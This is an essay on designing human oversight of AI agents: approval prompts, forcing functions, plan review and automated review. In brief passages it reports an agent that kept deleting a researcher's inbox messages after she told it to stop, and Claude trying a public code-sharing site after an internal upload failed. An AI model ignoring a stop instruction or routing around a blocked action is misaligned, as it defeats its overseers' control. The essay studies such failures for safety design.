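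The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns pass without intervening. Like a 97 percent approval rate, that figure proves little by itself, because there may have been nothing to correct. The reasons for interrupting are more informative. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing damage isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have had that effect. People seem to interrupt mostly to get better work out of the agent, and someone watching for that purpose may not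 notice a leaked password.

Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene. The first claim is well supported, because people do badly with a long series of prompts. The second depends on the action. A developer can stop an agent that is spending ten minutes on the wrong redesign and, as Anthropic notes, software is easy to test afterwards. But deleting a folder or sending an email can finish before anyone has read the line on the screen.

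The agent also has to stop when told. Yan cites a safety researcher who had instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

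## Compliance-forcing designs: making people check

People approve most of an agent's requests without much thought, and some turn the requests off. An obvious response is to make them check. Researchers who study how people use equipment use the term "forcing function" for a design that stops people from continuing until they have completed a required step. Many cash machines, for example, don't pay out until the customer has taken back the card, which is why few customers leave it behind.

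A security step can force three different things:

- The act: the person has to respond before the work continues, as when an agent waits for a "Yes" or a "No".
- Attention: the person has to take in the important information, such as the name of the database that a command will delete.
- The correct decision: the system goes ahead only if the person's response is right for the case in hand.

Bella's compliance-forcing design leaves people no way to proceed except the prescribed one, and is meant to ensure that they make the correct decision. Many real forcing functions ensure only that people act. That is enough for the cash machine, because every customer should take the card. An ordinary approval prompt forces people to respond, but they still approve harmful commands.

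### Warnings that block the task

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested whether browser warnings work better when they interrupt people. Sixty people came to a laboratory for what they thought was a study of online shopping. They bought paper clips on Amazon and a cheap item on eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a phishing email that threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link to a fake login page.

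The Firefox warning and one Internet Explorer warning blocked the page until the person chose to leave or continue. Another Internet Explorer warning was a small pop-up that offered no choice. A control group saw no warning.

| Warning | Participants | Clicked on a phishing link | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocking | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, blocking | 20 | 19 | 9 |
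| Internet Explorer, pop-up | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The pop-up did no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the person was typing by then, the keystrokes dismissed it.

The two blocking warnings forced the same act, but with very different results. Half of the people in the Internet Explorer group said they recognised the warning, compared with 20 percent in the Firefox group, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for expired certificates, so its users had probably learned to click through. (People used the browser they already had, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

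Some people did the right thing without understanding why. Two Internet Explorer users closed the window without reading the warning, clicked on the link again, and repeated this four or five times before concluding the website was broken. Egelman and colleagues call this "failing safely". About a third of the people who heeded a warning still believed the emails were genuine and that they would lose their orders. Their misunderstanding didn't matter much because leaving a phishing site is always right, but neither approving nor denying is always the right response to an approval prompt.

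### Dialogs that make people use the key field

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues also tried to force attention. They paid online workers to review three games websites, one of which the researchers secretly ran. That site showed a fake Windows dialog asking to install software. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

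Each of the 2,277 people who reached the dialog saw one of 12 versions. In one, they could install the software only after retyping the publisher's name. In a second experiment, with 573 people, a game requested access to either a harmless cookie or every file on the computer. One version of the dialog made people wait ten seconds while a moving highlight led their eyes to the permission.

The table shows some of the results. The values of d′ (the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones) and c (the tendency to approve) are calculated from the approval rates.

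| Dialog | Harmful request approved | Harmless request approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, plain | 61% | 63% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Installation, retyping | 32% | 60% | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Permission, plain | 51% | 57% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Permission, ten-second wait | 19% | 24% | 0.16 | −0.80 |
| Permission, retyping | 7% | 23% | 0.74 | −1.10 |

With the plain installation dialog, people barely distinguished Microsoft from the impostor. Retyping the name helped them tell the two apart, and they still installed the genuine software almost as often. With the ten-second wait, people approved far fewer harmful requests but also far fewer harmless ones, and d′ didn't improve. They seem to have given up rather than thought harder. The permission figures are rough because only 28 to 37 people saw each wait or retyping version.

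Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake name, 31 installed the software anyway. Eight of the 31 couldn't pick the name out of a list afterwards. The other 23 could, so they had noticed the name and still made the wrong decision. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the fake name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A third experiment tested whether these devices still work after repetition. Participants dismissed the same dialog for two and a half minutes, and then a line of its text changed to an instruction to press "No". Only 14 percent of those with a plain dialog responded the first time, compared with 59 percent of those with a five-second wait and a moving highlight, and nearly three quarters of those who had to retype text.

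Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Harder to Ignore* and added groups who had seen the dialog fewer times. Without any device, the share of people who responded fell to a third with more repetition. Some devices also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not. This is good evidence that forcing can counteract habituation, at least for a few minutes. However, the task involved no danger, and annoyed participants may have been keener to try "No".

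### Number matching

Many services send a notification to the user's phone after someone enters the correct password, and the user taps "Approve" to allow the login. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how someone who has stolen a password can trigger hundreds of notifications until the victim approves one by accident or out of annoyance.

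An attacker can also log in at the same moment as the victim. Prakash, Chua and colleagues simulated this with 75 pairs of users and attackers in *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in "Just Tap" Push-based Authentication* (2021). Only 5 percent of people raised any doubt about the second notification, and most approved both.

With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the user has to type into the phone app. A victim who didn't start the login has no number to type, so even a fed-up victim can't approve it. If two requests arrive together, the number on the victim's screen works only for the victim's own login.

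A similar design works much less well. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested a system that displays a code on both the login screen and the phone and asks the user to approve if the codes match. Sixty-five participants each went through 24 logins. They approved more than 95 percent of the genuine ones, but also about half of the fraudulent ones. The codes were enough to expose every attack, but users could tap "Approve" without comparing them, whereas with number matching the server makes the comparison.

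Number matching therefore comes close to forcing the correct decision, because the question of whether the person holding the phone started the login has a definite answer that a machine can check. CISA still treats it as an interim measure, weaker than login methods that resist phishing. A fake login page could display the number from the attacker's login, and the victim would copy it.

A matching number could similarly prove that an agent's request came from the session the user has open, but it wouldn't show whether the agent should delete the files.

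### Ceremonies in which the habit is safe

The designs so far are meant to interrupt habits. *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication* (Karlof, Tygar and Wagner, 2009) instead proposes relying on habits. In a conditioned-safe ceremony, people learn a habit through ordinary use, and the same habit protects them during an attack.

Their example is the procedure by which a bank's website comes to recognise a customer's new computer:

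1. The customer enters a username and password on a computer that the website doesn't recognise.
2. The website emails the customer a link that contains a random code and works only once.
3. The customer clicks on the link, and the browser sends the code to the genuine website.
4. The website stores a token on that computer, which identifies it in future, and cancels the link.

Suppose a fake website has captured the customer's password. The attacker enters it on the genuine website, which emails the customer a link containing a code the attacker needs. If the customer clicks the link out of habit, the code goes to the genuine website and becomes useless to anyone else. The attacker therefore has to persuade the customer to do something unfamiliar, such as pasting the link into the fake page or forwarding the email.

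Many banks instead used challenge questions, such as the name of a favourite teacher. An attacker can put the same question on a fake page, so the customer's habit of answering helps the attacker. The genuine site can warn customers about this, but the attacker will leave the warning off the fake page. The email method avoids this problem because the warning arrives with the link.

In *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols*, Karlof, Tygar and Wagner describe how they planned to test this. For a week, participants would log in from their own computers to predict which films would earn the most, believing that their winnings were building up in their accounts. After five predictions, the researchers would simulate an attack, either asking participants for their challenge answers or claiming that the email system had a fault and asking for the link. The eventual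 study had 200 participants, and they found the email method significantly more secure. They didn't test attacks such as taking over somebody's email account, which would have been unethical.

Approval prompts are more like challenge questions. A developer gets into the habit of pressing "Yes" by approving harmless commands, and the same response lets a harmful command run. To make that habit safe, a designer would have to limit what "Yes" can do. For example, pressing "Yes" could run the command on a copy of the project, and the developer would then apply the result to the real project through a separate, less familiar step. This would work only if the separate step stayed rare, because a developer who did it forty times a day would soon do it by reflex too.

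### Applying these devices to agents

The experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues measured how people respond to an agent's requests. None of them compared an ordinary prompt with one that made people wait, type or swipe, so the case for these devices depends on the older studies.

A typed confirmation works if the person has to type the words that show the danger. For example, when a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which belonged to somebody else. If the program had made the user type the job's name, the user might well have noticed the mistake. But the designer has to know which words matter. A developer who retypes `npm test` learns nothing about what the agent has put in the configuration file.

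Number matching is useful because the number comes from a different screen, whereas a user can copy a job's name from the prompt without thinking. A better version of the job-name check could ask "Which job do you want to cancel?" before revealing the agent's choice, and then compare the two. The user's knowledge would then be an independent check. This would suit a few serious actions, but hardly every command in a long session.

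In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a related idea, "cognitive forcing functions", which were meant to make people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. In one version, people had to make their own decision first. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when they were given ordinary explanations, but they gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An agent's user faces a harder task, because the agent may propose dozens of actions in a session and the user may have no opinion of their own about most of them.

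A plain delay looks less promising. People can look at something else while they wait, and the ten-second wait in the permission experiment did not improve judgement. A short delay might still catch slips, such as pressing "Yes" a moment too soon.

Planted test requests could address the rare-target effect. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful and the program adds 40 fake harmful ones, about 1 request in 21 should be refused instead of 1 in 100. Anthropic's experiment shows that a program can do this safely, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measured their vigilance and couldn't show whether regular tests would improve it. People might also learn to recognise the fakes. If the planted commands are all as blatant as the ones in that experiment, practice on them may not help people much in catching subtler overreach.

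The crudest option is to require approval of every action, as ChatGPT's chat mode did for actions covered by a permission. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. Compulsory approval makes people answer each request but doesn't ensure that they check it. In Yan's experiment, people who had to answer every request still let through about 40 percent of the overreach.

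### The cost of forcing

The added time may seem small. In the habituation experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, making people swipe the mouse across the important text added three or four seconds, even after practice. Anthropic writes that developers may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. At four seconds each, a hundred swipes would take less than seven minutes.

But people judge a security measure by how much of a burden it feels, and they can refuse to carry it. In the permission experiment, many people who had to retype text didn't grant even the harmless request. A developer who feels the same way about an agent can switch to bypass mode. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiredness with approval prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. (This is a customer story in a product announcement, so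 it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.)

Avoidance can cancel out the benefit of a forcing device. Suppose that ordinary prompts stop 45 percent of harmful actions and a forcing device raises this to 70 percent. If 36 percent of users respond by turning off all prompts, the device stops 70 percent of harmful actions for the remaining 64 percent, or about 45 percent overall. This is no better than ordinary prompts, and the users who turned prompts off are much less safe than before. An employer can prevent this by disabling bypass mode, but then has to expect other workarounds.

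Forcing devices therefore make the most sense for actions that are both rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a production database. The interruption is then easier to justify, and people have less chance to get used to it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law can also force an organisation to have somebody oversee an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so the article could well cover an agent that sorts job applications, but it doesn't cover an ordinary programming agent.

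Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

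An inspector can check most of this by looking at job descriptions, training records and whether a stop button exists, but these don't show whether the overseer was paying attention at a given time. Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since the students in Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment had passed a quiz on the rule they later broke. An organisation could measure attention with planted cases, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

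Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. An amendment may have since replaced the original dates.

### Forcing the agent instead

Designers can also restrict the agent instead of trying to change people's behaviour. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies", categories of action that the reviewing model should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials, which apply even if an employee asks for the action.

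This is the closest that current agents come to a conditioned-safe ceremony. A developer's habit of pressing "Yes" can't authorise the upload, so an attacker would have to talk the developer into an unusual step. But a hard denial in auto mode still depends on a model recognising the action, whereas ordinary software enforces a deny rule or a sandbox.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency and be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. Strict enforcement also requires very exact rules, and none of the 21 research proposals they reviewed proves that its enforcement software works correctly.

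In one respect, a sandbox fits the idea of a compliance-forcing design better than a typed confirmation does. A sandbox with no network access prevents anyone from approving a leak from inside it, just as a computer-chosen password prevents anyone from picking a bad one. Both remove the wrong option, so neither relies on anyone's attention. Bella's comparison with factory parts that are hard to fit wrongly also suits the sandbox well.

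But these limits force the agent to comply, and they force the user to comply only in some configurations. For example, an employee may be unable to change the company's deny rules, while a developer can leave auto mode with a keystroke. The studies of warnings and dialogs provide no evidence on how well such limits hold, so engineering tests are needed to find out.

An agent may also look for a way around an obstacle, which a badly fitting part cannot do. Anthropic reports that after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewing model blocked it. A rule that covers only one route may therefore lead the agent to try another, so the limit has to cover every route to the harmful outcome. This is feasible for network access, which a sandbox can block completely. It is much harder for deleting old branches, because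 the access the agent needs to do the job also lets it delete branches it shouldn't.

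## Beautiful designs: making people want to check

People who resent a check may find a way to switch it off. Bella and Viganò hoped to avoid the resentment by making security part of something people enjoy. In the 2019 study of "beautification", Bella and colleagues restate the three requirements behind this idea:

1. Security is a primary and inherent feature of the system.
2. It is not separate from what the system does for the user.
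3. It contributes to a very positive experience, and in the end makes that experience beautiful.

The tills in Christianson's pub chain meet all three fairly well, because signing in also took staff back to their unfinished orders. An approval prompt meets the first requirement at most. It interrupts the work, and the user gains only permission to carry on.

Beauty in this sense is different from usability and comprehension. A step is usable if people can complete it quickly and without mistakes, and they comprehend it if they know what it does. Pressing "Yes" at an approval prompt is quick and easy, but people don't look forward to it. People can enjoy scanning a WhatsApp code without understanding what it does. Employees who use a gadget to stop their screens from locking know what the lock is for but hate it anyway.

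### What people call beautiful

Bella and colleagues first asked 100 online workers how they felt about three security procedures. For each one, respondents could tick any of eight words, including "annoying", "fun" and "beautiful". Only 2 people called a bank's code-generating device beautiful, while 48 called it essential and 41 reassuring. Respondents gave similar answers about a web password that had to follow rules on length and characters. The third procedure was the password to a children's secret club, like the one in *Peppa Pig*, which 66 people called fun but only 12 called beautiful.

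The researchers used these answers, and those to an open question about improving cybersecurity, to draw up four guidelines: don't make people carry anything, use the sense of belonging to a group, simplify the rules, and use biometrics. They then presented old and new versions of four ceremonies to another 100 online workers and 24 computing and mathematics students, and asked which version of each was more beautiful.

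Both groups clearly preferred the new way of voting in Italian elections, which required an electronic identity document but no separate voting card. They also preferred to enter a secure building with only a fingerprint rather than a fingerprint and an identity document. Opinion was split on the other two comparisons. To unlock a laptop, 54 percent of the online workers preferred typing a password to using a smartwatch, but 62.5 percent of the students preferred the watch. The online workers divided almost evenly between strict and relaxed password rules, while nearly 60 percent of the students chose the strict ones, perhaps because they thought strict rules were safer.

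Both of the popular redesigns gave people one less thing to bring, so their appeal may have been convenience rather than beauty. At the redesigned building entrance, guards also no longer check returning visitors' identity documents. Bella and colleagues acknowledge that beauty could reduce security, for example if people choose weak passwords.

Researchers returned to the question in 2022 with three larger or more detailed studies. In the first, they asked 250 people what was beautiful about buying a train ticket on a smartphone and showing it during the journey. The answers were mostly about simplicity, convenience, modernity, and assurance that the technology was secure and reliable.

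In the second study, 309 people compared logging in by password with several alternatives. Most chose a smart bracelet or a look into the webcam as the most beautiful. Beauty ratings for these two correlated moderately with convenience, simplicity and modernity but only weakly with security. The weak correlation may just mean that people couldn't judge how secure an unfamiliar bracelet was. Still, people can evidently find a ceremony beautiful without finding it especially safe.

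The third study had 41 people rank 26 statements about a security ceremony by how much they agreed with them. The rankings revealed five shared points of view. For example, some people cared most about using a device they already carried, and others about saving paper. A designer will therefore have trouble pleasing everybody, even with something as simple as a ticket.

Neither the 2019 study nor the 2022 studies measured whether people behave more securely in a beautiful ceremony than in an ordinary one, for example by counting mistakes, skipped steps or successful attacks. They found out what people like, which was mostly less effort, as a usability researcher would probably have guessed. The 2022 researchers partly concede this, though they think modernity, which for many people included being environmentally friendly, sets beauty apart from usability.

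### Plan review and the 39 percent

Of the ways to oversee an agent, plan review comes closest to Bella and Viganò's second requirement, because the user checks the agent and improves the work at the same time. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a new part of a user interface. Before changing anything, the agent reads the related files, finds where the new part belongs and drafts a plan that lists the files it would modify. The developer has a selfish reason to read the plan, since a misunderstanding is much easier to correct there than in finished code. If the plan also includes deleting something important, the developer may notice that too.

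Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely, which may be true, but the two rates aren't directly comparable.

One reason is that a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, and rejects the plan if they object to any of them. The chance of rejecting a plan with n steps is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or about 39 percent for 16 steps, even if the user is no fussier about each step than about each command. Developers also tend to ask for plans when a task is large or unclear, as Felder and colleagues' interviews show, so there is more to disagree about.

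The other problem is that users may reject a plan because they caught a danger or because they wanted something done differently. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that offers two answers to a plan, "approve" and "revise", so a developer who wants a different file name has to give the same answer as one who has noticed that the plan would wipe a database. Anthropic doesn't report why users reject plans in Claude Code. I suspect most rejections are about preferences, since ordinary plans presumably contain many more debatable choices than dangerous ones. An experiment could test this by planting harmful steps in plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

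### How carefully people read plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about their use of plans. Six said that they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Checking the result more closely than the plan is sensible if the worst outcome is bad code, but it doesn't help if carrying out the plan does the damage.

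Another practitioner had answered so many confirmation requests that they said yes to everything out of habit and no longer discussed the plan. This habit can apparently spread from prompts to plans, even though plans have more interesting content.

Even a careful reader would miss some flaws. One plan proposed a design that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki. The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its proposal would work.

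Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, which presents an agent's plan in a structured form instead of the usual block of text. Developers can challenge the agent's assumptions, edit each phase and add criteria the finished work has to meet. Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they spent longer reviewing plans, commented more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control.

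This is probably the closest that research on agents comes to a beautiful check. Extra checking usually feels like a burden, but these developers checked more and reported a better experience in at least one respect. However, they also felt more ready to accept the agent's intended work, which is an improvement only if the plans were good enough to accept.

An earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant in a simulation of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, step in while the assistant carried it out, do both or do neither. Editing helped repair some faulty plans but made some good ones worse. It also didn't help people trust good plans and distrust bad ones, probably because the bad ones looked plausible;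 one participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. The assistant got the task wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a plan of the highest quality. That share would probably be lower with today's much more capable agents, but checking a plan still doesn't cover what the agent does with it. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow.

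Asking for changes may also reassure people more than it should. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) suggests that users can come to trust a model more after it refines a plan, even if its planning hasn't improved. The same model writes both versions, so the second may contain the same mistake with clearer wording.

### Checks that save the user time

Another way to make people want a check is to put it where it saves them work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and converting invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

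Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for choosing when to check. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is correct, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time for the remaining checks and repairs is:

T(i, j) = C + P₀ × T\*(j) + Σ Pₘ × [D(m) + R(m) + T\*(m − 1)]

- C is the time the user needs for the check.
- P₀ is the probability that the agent has made no error since step i.
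- Pₘ is the probability that its first error was at step m. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j.
- D(m) is the time the user needs to find and correct that error.
- R(m) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- T\* is the expected time from a given step onwards if all later checks come at the best points.

Each check takes the user time C, but checking less often leaves more steps to search and redo after an error. A program finds the schedule with the lowest expected time by working backwards from the last step.

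The researchers then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29 percent when the error came early and almost nothing when it came in the middle, and they took slightly longer when it came late.

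Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred the scheduled checks, and 77 percent disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. People can welcome an interruption, at least if it saves them from starting over. But six of the seven trials each person completed contained an error, so a check was usually worth the trouble. If nearly all of Claude Code's requests are harmless, its users have much less reason to check.

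The errors were also ordinary, such as fetching a tomato instead of an onion. Eighty-three percent of participants agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how well people caught harmful actions. Their formula includes only time, so unless somebody adds another factor, a deleted database counts as a minor problem if the agent can quickly run the step again. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest including money and risk, and making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions.

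### A better display and false confidence

Checking may also be more appealing if the evidence is easier to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows a trace, which is a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

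In the first study, participants found the trace long and repetitive and missed small but important errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of the agent's work. The table shows how often people recognized wrong answers and the average rank they gave each summary (lower is better).

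| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average preference rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 2.75 |
| Text with citations | 52% | 2.17 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 2.08 |

Participants preferred the summary that helped them most, which gives some support to beautiful designs. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. But when participants also ranked the full trace, they liked it least and yet ranked it first for helping them check the answer.

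In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace, with links to the evidence for each item. Participants used both this display and the ordinary one. Those who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent.

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small rise in overall performance happened only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new display.

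Their confidence changed more. When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. The sample is small and the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the increase is worrying. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed. A requirement got a tick if the agent had recorded it as met, even when the agent was wrong. A faster review that misses the same number of errors may be worthwhile for a busy user, but not if the extra confidence leads them to skip a second look.

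### Enjoying the check and judging the case

In a scripted step, such as signing in to a till, it is enough for people to enjoy doing it. Someone who enjoys reviewing an agent's plans will presumably review more of them, but may still approve a bad one. A pleasant review could even make approval more likely, if people feel they have done their part by taking an interest.

Yan's experiment shows that people's feelings about a design may reveal little about how well it protects them. Participants reported high control under all three designs, although those who wrote their own rules were the least protected. Participants also rated the effort required, their uncertainty, their understanding of their decisions and their willingness to use the interface with a real assistant. None of these ratings differed reliably between the rule-writers and either of the other groups. A company choosing a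 design from these ratings would have had little reason to avoid the least protective one.

Yan could have missed a modest difference in feelings because the groups were small. People who felt in control weren't necessarily mistaken, since some may have wanted the extras they approved. But the ratings would be a poor substitute for counting how often people failed to stop the agent from overstepping.

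A defender of beautiful designs can reply that people have to look at a request before they can judge it. This is true, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose a reviewer reads a share w of the harmful requests, refuses a share h of those they read, and approves the rest without reading them. The hit rate is then:

H = w × h

A reviewer who reads 30 percent of the harmful requests and refuses half of those stops 15 percent. If a more attractive design persuades the same person to read 60 percent, they stop 30 percent without getting any better at judging. The longer reviews with Waypoint suggest that a design can have this kind of effect.

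The reply assumes that h stays the same. If the attractive design also halved the reviewer's chance of refusing what they read, the whole gain would disappear. Even a reviewer who read everything would stop only half of the harmful requests, so an attractive design can't replace the knowledge needed to recognise them. Reviewers' interest may also fade. Felder and colleagues cite a study in which people who had seen more code changes written by agents approved more of them and commented on them less.

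Beauty should help most where a dangerous action is also bad work. A developer who cares about a project will object to a plan that deletes a colleague's branches for much the same reason they would object to a badly designed feature. But a feature can work perfectly while the agent leaks a password, so interest in the feature gives nobody a reason to look for the leak. The plan may not mention the leak either, if a malicious web page triggers it after the user has approved the plan.

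## Invisible designs: checks that run without the user

A developer with no reason to look for a leaked password probably won't find one, no matter how pleasant the review screen is. An invisible design checks for leaked passwords without relying on the developer to look.

Security can become invisible in two ways. The security step can merge with something the person does anyway, as when an iPhone 5S reads its owner's fingerprint as they press the button to wake the screen. The person still performs the step, but without extra effort. Or a machine can take over the person's whole part in the ceremony, which removes their mistakes but also whatever they knew or would have noticed.

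When an agent's actions are reviewed automatically, a model approves or blocks each one in the user's place, so the user normally has nothing to do. But the decision depends partly on evidence of consent in the user's ordinary messages. Somebody who types "delete the branch called test-2" has authorised a deletion just by asking for the work, and may not realise that the wording of a request now matters for security.

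### Boarding a plane with six checks, two checks and none

Bella's gate attendant is the closest figure in his typology to an overseer, because the attendant decides whether somebody else may proceed. In the traditional ceremony, as Bella reconstructs it, the passenger hands over an identity document and a boarding pass, and the attendant does six things:

1. Check that the identity document is genuine and still valid.
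2. Compare the passenger's face with the photo.
3. Check that the boarding pass is valid.
4. Compare the names on the two documents.
5. Compare the flight number on the pass with the flight at the gate.
6. Scan the pass and compare it with what the airport's database returns.

Bella suspects that repeating all these checks for a long queue makes attendants tired and bored and leads them to take shortcuts. He cites news reports of passengers who boarded the wrong plane, one of whom complained after landing in the wrong city. He has also noticed that when the pass is on a phone, attendants routinely skip the third check and leave it to the scanner, plausibly because nobody knows how to do it.

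His second version gets rid of the boarding pass. The gate reads an electronic identity document, verifies it cryptographically and looks up the passenger's next flight. The attendant only checks that the passenger's face matches the document and that the flight on the display matches the one at the gate. In the third version, the gate does both checks, using a fingerprint or face scan, and the attendant has nothing to do. In the fourth, the passenger doesn't need a document, because the system looks up their face in a database built from passport applications.

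A tired attendant can't skip a check that the machine runs. This is a good argument for automating these six checks, because each has a definite answer that a chip or a database can store, and the attendant contributes attention but no knowledge of their own.

Bella acknowledges that the machine may miss suspicious behaviour. Watching for it isn't one of the six checks, so a designer who automates the checks one at a time could unintentionally lose this safeguard.

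Some questions about an agent's actions are just as definite, such as whether a file is inside the project folder, but others are less so, such as what a user meant by "old branches".

### What hidden security has cost elsewhere

Software updates are probably the best-documented case of a security task being automated. Microsoft made automatic installation the default in Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in 2004. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) cites a study that found 90 percent of computers with that release fully up to date, compared with 5 percent of those with the previous one. Some of the difference may come from who had installed the new release, but it is very large.

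Wash and colleagues studied how software that runs without the user affects people's understanding of their computers. They recruited 37 graduate students who had Windows 7 laptops and no formal training in managing computers. In a survey and an interview, the students described what they thought their computers were doing and what they wanted them to do. The computers' logs recorded what had happened. Twenty-eight of the 37 misunderstood something about what their computers were doing, and over half couldn't get them to do what they wanted.

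Windows had made this fairly difficult. By default, it downloaded updates and scheduled them to install at three in the morning, which left the user some time to install them by hand first. If an automatic installation needed a restart, Windows showed a ten-minute countdown that the user could postpone but not cancel.

Many of the students' computers were safer than the students intended. Wash and colleagues conclude that making updates easier to use might not make people more secure, since somebody who understands the settings can also use them to put off an important fix. These students lost some understanding and control, but they were often better protected.

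That protection can fail later. In interviews for *Betrayed By Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) found that non-expert Windows users who had a bad experience with one update often declined later ones, including security fixes. Even an unwelcome change to a program's appearance could put them off updating. A reviewing model that blocks legitimate work might likewise lead a user to switch to bypass mode.

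The evidence on email encryption is more mixed. A 2013 study compared a program that encrypted messages automatically with a different one in which people encrypted by hand, and the manual program helped people understand what was happening and avoid mistakes. *Leading Johnny to Water* (Atwater, Bocovich and colleagues, 2015) connects this result to trust in software that shows people the encrypted text. But the two programs also differed in other ways, so *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) compared manual and automatic versions of the same program. The two versions did equally well, which suggests that hiding a security step doesn't always reduce people's understanding of it.

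Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007) raise a more general objection in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*. They point out that automation takes security decisions away from users and gives them to the system, or to a remote service or organisation that sets the policy. Somebody still decides, but without knowing the user's circumstances. This matters little for a security patch, which nearly everyone should install, but a lot for a command that is right in one project and disastrous in another.

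### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's deny and ask rules still apply in auto mode. Otherwise, Anthropic describes the review as follows:

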